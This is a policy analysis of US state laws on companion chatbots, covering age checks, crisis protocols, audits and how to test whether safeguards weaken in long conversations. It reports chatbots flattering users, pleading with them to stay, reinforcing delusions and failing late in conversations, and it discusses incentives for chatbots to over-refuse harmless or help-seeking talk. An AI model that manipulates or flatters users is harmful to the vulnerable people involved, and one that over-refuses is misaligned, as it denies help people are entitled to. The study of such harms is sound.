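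Another New York law, Article 45-B, deals with AI companions built into social and gaming platforms. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) excludes game characters that stay within the fiction and do not encourage talk about the player's real life or feelings. The fantasy innkeeper discussed earlier would be excluded, but Article 48 would still apply to her.

### Who appears in the cases?

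Only 7 per cent of the people in the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed were recorded as minors. The two best-documented deaths were of teenagers, and parents' accounts of such deaths have shaped debate in state legislatures. MultiState notes that the press has also reported suicides by adults who had relationships with chatbots.

In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2025, 64 per cent of American teenagers said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they did so daily. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 59 per cent, while 9 per cent used the companion app Character.AI. A law that covered only companion apps would therefore miss most of teenagers' chatbot use.

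Neither set of figures shows whether minors or adults are at greater risk. Comparing the risk would require knowing how many people in each age group were harmed and how many use chatbots in similar ways. The case record can't supply the first number, because it depends on someone filling in a form, finding the chat logs or hiring a lawyer. For example, an adult who lived alone may have nobody to search their phone after they die, as a parent might for a child.

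Two state measures may produce better records. Adam's Law requires California's attorney general to set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots by January 2028, and the text in GovBuddy does not limit it to complaints about children. Colorado's draft rules put users aged 18 to 24 in a separate age category from older adults. If the final rules require operators to report by category, the state will have some information about young adults, although companies would be counting alerts rather than injuries.

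### Who is protected?

Crisis protocols generally cover users of every age, and so do many AI disclosures, but the rules on flattery, romance and emotional dependence leave out most adults.

Nebraska's extra protections for children apply only to a "minor account holder", so a child who uses a chatbot without an account gets none of them, including the recurring AI notice. Colorado's law covers users with and without accounts.

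The laws also differ on when an operator must treat someone as a minor. The example in the table is a 15-year-old who enters a false adult birth date and later mentions her ninth-grade homework.

| What triggers the protections | Law | Would she be protected? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows the user is a minor | California SB 243, until the end of 2026 | Probably not, unless the operator had noticed the remark |
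| The operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Washington | Yes if the chatbot is directed to minors; otherwise probably not |
| The operator knows or has reason to believe it | Oregon | Probably, because the remark is a reason to believe it |
| The operator has actual knowledge or "reasonable certainty" | Nebraska | Unclear; one remark may not be enough |
| The operator must estimate users' ages | Colorado | Yes, if the estimate is right |
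| The operator must determine ages or protect everyone | Adam's Law | Yes, unless an accepted method identifies her as an adult |
| The operator must establish that the user is an adult | New York Article 48 | Yes, unless an approved method identifies her as an adult |

A rule based only on actual knowledge gives operators a reason not to find out whether users are minors. Gluck thinks Oregon's wording probably requires operators to act on contextual signs of age. She also notes that Washington's law neither defines "directed to minors" nor authorises a regulator to define it. Tobey and colleagues explain that Georgia requires age estimation only where it is proportionate to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features.

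Article 48 also uses the phrase "actual knowledge" in its definition of a covered minor, but not knowing that a user is a minor does not by itself allow an operator to provide the restricted features. Under the text from the New York State Senate, the operator must also have used a permitted method to establish that the user is an adult. A user's own claim to be an adult is not enough, although an operator may accept a user's claim to be a minor.

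California relies on two systems already in its law to determine users' ages. When someone opens a chatbot app, the phone's operating system or app store sends the operator an age signal that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The signal doesn't work for a chatbot in a web browser, so the operator must meet the age-assurance standard in California's social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the proposed rules under that law allow facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods, but not self-declaration.

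The app route may be easier to get around than the browser route. The signal passes on an age someone entered when setting up the device, so a child who borrows a parent's tablet could appear to be an adult.

### How accurate is age estimation?

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of software that estimates age from a face. On one set of photos, the average error of the best software had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 in 2014. Errors were usually larger for women's faces than for men's.

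An average error of three years is a problem for people close to the legal age. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on a person's true age, the software would classify about 30 per cent of 16-year-olds as 18 or older. An operator could instead require anyone who appears younger than 25 to show other proof of age. Only about 1 per cent of 16-year-olds would then pass without it, but about 85 per cent of 21-year-olds would need it. Without a more accurate method, an operator can let fewer children through only by asking more young adults for proof.

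Major chatbots also infer age from behaviour. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT, using signals such as account age, the times of day when someone is active and the age they have given. If the system mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can verify their age, for example with a selfie. This corrects only one kind of error, because a teenager mistaken for an adult has little reason to report it.

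Compliance with the laws mostly depends on whether the operator used an acceptable method to determine a user's age, not on whether the result was correct. That is fair to an operator that made an honest mistake, but a child misclassified as an adult still loses the protections.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

An operator can also bar minors from open-ended chat. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would do this for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and lower that limit before the cut-off. It planned to offer them other features, such as making videos and stories, and to introduce new age checks.

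Adam's Law gives operators an incentive to exclude children. An operator that does so needs only to comply with the age rules and publish a description of how it complies. It avoids the risk assessment, the crisis protocol for children and the fourteen rules on behaviour. If an age check lets a child through by mistake, the child will be using a product that the operator may never have tested for children.

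The ban took a risky product away from the teenagers it reached, but that does not show that they were better off. They may have spent the time with friends, switched to an app with weaker safeguards or given a false age to regain access. To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow the same teenagers across products, and Character.AI's usage figures do not show what they did elsewhere.

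There is clearer evidence that excluding minors did not make Character.AI safe for the vulnerable adults who remained. In 2026, after the ban, Liao and colleagues still found harmful behaviour in most of their test conversations with its characters.

### Objections on privacy and speech

Age checks affect adults too, because an operator can't identify minors without checking everyone. An adult may have to show their face or an identity document to a company that also holds their private conversations. Under Adam's Law, adults whose age the operator has not determined get the children's version, including its two-hour daily limit.

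Supporters reply that an age check doesn't have to reveal much. A California State Senate press release calls the state's age signal "privacy protective", and the signal gives the operator an age bracket instead of a name or birth date. New York requires operators to delete information collected for an age check immediately after using it, unless another law requires them to keep it. Until the attorney general's rules are in force, operators there must also offer at least one method that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. These are substantial safeguards, but users cannot easily verify that a company has deleted a photo.

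Business groups also argue that the rules will shut minors out. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) cites a May 2026 memo in which the Business Council of New York State wrote that the bill behind Article 48 "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, answered that lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. The Business Council's claim is too strong if it means a legal ban, because Article 48 prohibits features, not access. It is more plausible as a prediction, because an operator that can't reliably remove every opinion and every trace of flattery may decide that excluding minors is cheaper. Teenagers would then lose a homework tool as well as a companion.

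The speech objection has support in Supreme Court decisions. In 2011, the Court struck down a California law that restricted the sale of violent video games to minors, holding that minors have free-speech rights too. But in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large amount of sexual material. Rules that keep sexual content from minors are therefore easier to defend than rules against opinions or flattery. To defend the second kind, states can argue that such rules regulate a product's design rather than its ideas, much as the judge in the Setzer case separated the app's lack of age checks from what its characters expressed.

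### Should adults have the same protection?

The argument for treating adults differently is mainly about choice. An adult may know that a romance is simulated and want it anyway. Some lonely people feel better after talking to a companion chatbot, at least for a while, and a state has no obvious right to decide that the comfort isn't worth the risk. Restrictions on what a chatbot may say to adults would also be harder to defend in court, because the state could not rely on its interest in protecting children.

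But the same reply can harm people of any age. The experiments on sycophantic advice, emotional pressure when users say goodbye, and warm chatbots all tested adults, and all found effects. Eighteen is also a poor cut-off for delusions, because legal protection ends just as the risk of psychotic illness is rising. These illnesses most often begin between the late teens and early thirties.

The argument from choice is strongest for things adults ask for, such as a romantic character. It is much weaker for behaviour they didn't request and may not recognise, such as a chatbot pleading with them to stay when they say goodbye. Washington already applies this distinction in one case, by barring chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

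Sycophancy is harder to classify. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, adults preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise, so a chatbot designed to respect their preference would differ from one designed to protect their interests. A person with a delusion may also want the chatbot to agree, but their illness may be causing that desire.

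## Could a law regulate the mechanisms directly?

A law could require operators to test their chatbots over long conversations, fix the failures they find and test again after each update. None of the companion laws clearly requires all of this, though Colorado's draft rules come closest. Adam's Law requires operators to assess risks to children but lets them choose the tests, so an operator may never look for failures that appear late in a conversation.

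Suppose a companion chatbot open to teenagers responds safely to 99 per cent of messages about self-harm when each is sent on its own, but to only 85 per cent of the same messages 40 turns into a conversation. Its operator has tested only single messages. Whether anyone discovers the problem before it hurts a child depends on how the law is designed.

### Risk assessments and audits

From July 2027, Adam's Law requires a "comprehensive risk assessment" before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. According to the text in GovBuddy, the assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm", describe the methods, and cite the public benchmarks and research the operator consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. It must also take reasonable measures against any risk it identifies.

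The law sets no conversation length, benchmark or pass mark. The operator in the example could report its 99 per cent score, cite a respected single-message benchmark and release the chatbot. A prosecutor could argue that an assessment that leaves out long conversations is not "comprehensive", since published research describes how safeguards weaken in them. But the prosecutor might not see the assessment until after an injury, because the law does not require the operator to publish it or send it to the state.

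Larger operators must also have an independent audit by January 2029 and another every two years, while smaller ones are exempt until 2032. The auditor reports whether the operator has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law, and describes the tests behind its safeguards. The auditor does not have to run any tests, so the chatbot in the example could pass.

An operator must get an extra audit before releasing a substantial modification if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. If an update made the chatbot less safe only in long conversations, an assessment based on single messages would show no increase, so the operator would not need the extra audit.

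The state receives a summary of each audit and can request the full report "for cause". The public gets only a high-level summary. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027. Only one version includes rules on auditors' independence and competence, presumably because AB 1405 would supply those rules if it took effect.

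### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's law requires "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors and "technically feasible measures" against sexual content. In *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, Wilson (2026) reports objections from parents of children harmed by chatbots and social media, who say this wording leaves too much to the technology companies.

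State Representative Richardson's *House Floor Amendment* would have required the attorney general to define such terms. The final act does not require rules, but the attorney general proposed some to clarify operators' duties, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

The August 2026 proposal from the Colorado Department of Law lists what the state would consider when judging whether measures against emotional dependence were reasonable:

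- whether the operator periodically tested its safeguards in "realistic scenarios involving minors", including scenarios where the chatbot might ask a child to keep secrets or use guilt to prolong a conversation
- whether the safeguards still worked after updates
- whether the operator monitored the chatbot and acted on users' reports
- whether it promptly fixed the weaknesses it found

A separate part of the proposal covers self-harm. It would require every operator to report each year how it tests its crisis protocols, how it finds their failures, and its reliability measurements over time. Operators would also have to explain how their protections for minors account for risks that "accumulate over time through continuous interaction". That wording comes closer than anything in Adam's Law to describing a safeguard that weakens during a conversation.

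The operator in the example could still submit only its single-message scores, but the state could then ask for a demonstration, which the operator would have 30 days to provide. If officials asked to see how the chatbot responds to a message about self-harm after 40 turns, they could find the problem without waiting for an injury. They would have to know to ask for a long conversation, because the proposal does not set a conversation length either.

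The proposal would also make counts of crisis referrals more informative. Operators would have to report the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to users who were at risk. That share would measure false alarms but not missed cases, although operators would also have to describe how they identify the cases they miss. For reminders, a continuous interaction would include pauses and separate chat threads, so opening a new chat would not restart the three-hour timer.

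These rules were still a draft in late October. The state released a revised version on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) notes that the revision keeps the start date of 1 January 2027. The attorney general promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of enforcement.

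### Connecticut's test

A legislature could instead forbid operators to offer minors a chatbot that could foreseeably cause certain harms. Tobey and colleagues describe Connecticut's law this way, but the law's text lets operators rely on industry-standard safeguards. California's AB 1064, which was vetoed, would have applied a foreseeability test.

Under that standard, the operator in the example would be responsible whether or not it had run the right test. Researchers have published evidence of failures in long conversations, so the operator could not easily claim that this one was a surprise.

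Any language model can foreseeably give some bad reply. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, notes that even developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer. Read literally, the test could keep minors from using any general-purpose assistant. A court would probably require more than a remote possibility, but operators would not know how much more until it ruled.

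Connecticut's industry standard avoids that problem, but the companies that the law regulates would largely determine how strict it is. The operator in the example may comply if its competitors also test only single messages, but the same chatbot may no longer meet the standard if they start testing long conversations.

### Lawsuits after an injury

Product-liability suits do not need an agreed test. In the case over Sewell Setzer's death, the judge let claims about the app's design proceed. A family could argue that a chatbot whose safeguards fail after 40 turns has a defective design, and could obtain chat logs and internal test results through the court process. Such suits can also protect adults, unlike most of the rules on chatbot behaviour. But lawsuits begin only after someone has been harmed, and Setzer's family settled before a trial could decide whether the design was to blame.

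States can also sue AI companies. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general warned the companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. In their letter, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), they called such outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users. The letter created no new duty, but it suggested that states might treat sycophancy as a consumer-protection problem. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their general consumer protection laws.

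Cases against social media companies show that this approach can work. JCOTS cites a $375 million verdict that New Mexico won against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design. It also describes how information about these platforms emerged slowly through whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits.

Liability can discourage testing as well as encourage it. If the operator in the example ran the longer test, it would have a document showing it knew about the failure. Under Adam's Law, the maximum penalty for an intentional violation is three times the maximum for a negligent one, so an operator that tested and then did nothing could face a larger penalty than one that never tested. With a duty to test, operators could not legally avoid this risk by skipping the test.

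| Legal design | Would it reveal the late failure? | When? | Does it protect adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law: assessment and audit | Only if the operator chooses long tests | Before release, if at all | No |
| Colorado's draft rules | Probably, if the state asks for the right demonstration | After release | Partly, through the crisis protocols |
| Ban on foreseeable harm | It gives the operator a strong reason to look | Before release, if the operator looks | Not in the versions discussed here |
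| Connecticut's industry standard | Only if long tests are normal in the industry | Before release, if at all | Not under this rule |
| Liability | Probably, through logs and internal tests | After an injury | Yes |

### What would a test standard have to specify?

A legislature could leave the details to a regulator, since they will change. The standard would need to settle at least these points:

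- **The product.** Testers should use the chatbot that customers use, with its memory, system prompt and classifiers. A test of the underlying model alone can miss both safeguards and failures.
- **The users.** The simulated users should include ordinary teenagers and people in distress as well as users who try to make the chatbot fail.
- **The length.** A regulator could base it on real use, for instance by requiring tests as long as the longest 5 per cent of minors' conversations.
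- **The comparison.** The same message should appear early in some conversations and late in others, so that testers can tell whether the safeguard has weakened.
- **The scoring.** Testers should report the share of conversations with any dangerous reply as well as the share of dangerous replies, and check automated scores against human ones.
- **Harmless requests.** A chatbot should lose points for refusing to discuss a sad novel or ending a conversation with someone who needs help.
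- **Repetition.** Operators should repeat the tests after each substantial update, with some scenarios that they have not seen before and so cannot train for.

Tests also need enough conversations to detect rare failures. If the chatbot in the example fails 15 per cent of the time at turn 40, the chance that 20 independent test conversations would all show no failure at that turn is 0.85²⁰, or about 4 per cent, so a small test would probably reveal a failure rate this high. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

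### Are current tests reliable enough?

They are good enough to find large failures but not to certify that a chatbot is safe, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose an automated judge catches 90 per cent of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe ones.

| True failure rate | Dangerous replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.5% | 1.7% | 15.2% |
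| 1% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The judge's errors barely affect the first result, but they nearly triple the second. A law that required a failure rate below 1 per cent could therefore punish an operator for the judge's mistakes. Human reviewers would help, but JCOTS cites a Stanford study that found flaws in experts' evaluations of mental-health AI too.

Comparisons between products are more dependable when the differences are large. The commission cites a test of 25 chatbots in simulated adolescent health crises. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for companion chatbots. Ordinary scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

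The evidence supports requiring operators to run long tests and report the results to the state, which would help it choose which chatbots to investigate. The evidence does not yet support a fixed pass mark. Even a good score would need to be checked against real use, because OpenAI's results from simulated and live conversations have disagreed.

### How did negotiation change Adam's Law?

The bill the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 had much stronger rules on testing and oversight than the law Governor Newsom signed in September.

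| Subject | Bill in July | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Had to consider children's vulnerabilities, differences between age groups and data from actual use | Must summarise evaluations and methods, with no express duty to use data from actual use |
| Audits | Every year, under rules written by the attorney general | First by 2029, then every two years, with no duty on the attorney general to write rules |
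| Access to audits | Full reports to the attorney general; anonymised data for researchers | A summary to the attorney general, with the full report on request for cause |
| Alerts to parents | Within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk of any covered harm | As soon as practicable for an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, but the operator may offer a helpline connection instead |
| Punitive damages | Expressly available | Not mentioned |

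The loss of the requirement to consider actual use matters most for the chatbot in the example, because its operator's records would contain the long conversations that the tests left out.

OpenAI helped negotiate the law, but the public record does not show which changes it won. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a source familiar with the talks described "intense negotiation" but could not say which points caused the most conflict. OpenAI said it had explained to lawmakers how its models work and how ChatGPT differs from social media. A spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

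Forlini links only one concession to a particular company, Anthropic. Because Anthropic does not admit users under 18, it negotiated an exemption from almost everything except the age rules.

OpenAI had also influenced the bill before these talks. Earlier in 2026, the company and Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after other advocacy groups objected, but according to the committee's analysis, the bill built on the measure's framework. OpenAI had previously supported efforts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. By September it was praising Adam's Law as a future standard.

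Not every change weakened the bill. The July version restricted push notifications during certain hours, while the law requires them to be off by default for children. The law also restricts chatbots from expressing romantic interest or encouraging users to rely on them emotionally. Neither restriction appears in the committee's summary of the earlier version.

TechNet, an industry group, had complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243. Lawmakers may have been trying to remove that overlap when they created the six-month gap in California's protections in 2027.

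### Proposals that would protect adults too

Data & Society, a research institute, wants states to regulate how chatbots behave toward users of all ages. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026) shares other critics' doubts about reminding users that a chatbot is a machine, because the users the institute interviewed already knew that. She wants states to treat sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions as safety failures, fund independent tests of how chatbots handle high-risk situations, and require operators to report both missed crises and false alarms.

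Oduro also proposes "downshifts", in which a chatbot becomes less emotionally intense after a set time or when a user shows signs of crisis. This would directly change how the conversation develops. But a sudden loss of warmth could distress a dependent user, so she is right to ask that clinicians help design the downshifts used in a crisis and that operators test them.

Virginia's commission similarly recommends that every chatbot start in a mode with limited sycophancy and no romantic or sexual conversation. Adults could choose other modes through an account. This would protect people from behaviour they had not asked for, but it would do less to protect someone whose delusion makes a more agreeable chatbot attractive.

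The commission also suggests exempting chatbots with built-in limits, such as a maximum of three hours of continuous use. A three-hour limit would not make the chatbot in the example safe, because a user can send 40 messages in well under an hour.

Child-safety groups mostly want stronger versions of the existing laws. Children Now and Encode supported the July version of Adam's Law but asked lawmakers to strengthen it. In Colorado, EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for tougher rules.

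### Practical objections

Business groups object to both vague terms and detailed rules. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the July bill "overly prescriptive" and also complained that its definition of sycophancy was subjective. These complaints are compatible because a rule can be detailed in one place and unclear in another, but fixing one problem can make the other worse. JCOTS points out that many states have no technical agency that could clarify vague wording after a law passes. Colorado's draft shows that an attorney general can provide some of that clarification.

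Time is a more immediate problem. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups complained at the October hearing about the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw adds that Colorado has published no estimate of compliance costs. Delaying new testing duties would be reasonable if operators still had to provide crisis referrals in the meantime.

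Companies have also tried to narrow the laws, and a testing rule can't reveal a late failure in a product that the law doesn't cover. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies want rules that would exempt some of their main products. According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after lawmakers added exemptions at the industry's request, including ones for video games and smart speakers.

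Strict rules could make chatbots refuse too often and drive users to products with weaker safeguards. An operator that faces penalties only for dangerous replies has a reason to make its chatbot end any conversation about suicide with a hotline number. A standard that also tested how the chatbot handles harmless requests would reduce this incentive, but it could not stop people from moving to a chatbot the law doesn't cover.

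Any list of known failures will become outdated as new models are released, and a two-year audit cycle is slow for products that change every few months. A new release can also be less safe than the last, as OpenAI's self-harm tests showed. A duty to retest after each update would stay useful longer than a list of phrases or a fixed benchmark.

### Free speech and federal preemption

Operators could argue that chatbot replies are protected speech, or that users have a right to receive them. JCOTS wrote in August that it was too early to say whether anyone would challenge the laws on these grounds. It recommends regulating design features instead of content, but the line between them isn't clear, because making a chatbot less sycophantic also changes what it says.

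A duty to test should be easier to defend than a ban on flattery because it does not prescribe any reply. It still carries some legal risk. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online services assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful content, finding that the requirement probably compelled speech. California could respond that Adam's Law concerns injuries caused by a company's own product, not opinions about other people's content.

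Differences between state laws create extra work, but some provisions reduce it. Adam's Law accepts a risk assessment prepared for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar. Colorado's draft would accept another state's annual report, with an appendix for anything missing. Shared paperwork does not resolve conflicts between the requirements themselves. For example, New York bans using the older safety information that California allows operators to keep.

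Congress could replace much of this. The SAFE BOTs Act would require AI disclosures, crisis policies and a break reminder after three hours for minors, and would block state laws on the same matters. It would also order a four-year study of chatbots' effects on minors' mental health. If courts read the ban on state laws broadly, the country could have only notices and referrals while the study is under way. The KIDS Act, which has passed the House, contains similar chatbot requirements.

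The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws exempted child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for that reason. This helps explain why adults have so few protections against harmful chatbot behaviour.

### Why start with reminders and referrals?

A legislature has good practical reasons to start with them. They cost little, and an official can check them by using the app. Easy checking matters because, as JCOTS notes, attorneys general often have few resources and many other consumer problems. Many of their offices lack the expertise to test whether a chatbot becomes more dangerous after 40 turns.

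Legislators can also adopt these measures before researchers agree on a test. JCOTS draws a similar lesson from social media, where companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation while people continued to report harm.

A visible measure can make the problem look solved. A legislature can reduce that risk by using its first law to collect the evidence it needs for the next one, such as test results and reports of missed crises and injuries. Virginia's commission proposes reviewing such data after a year. California passed Adam's Law before operators had filed their first annual reports on crisis referrals under SB 243.
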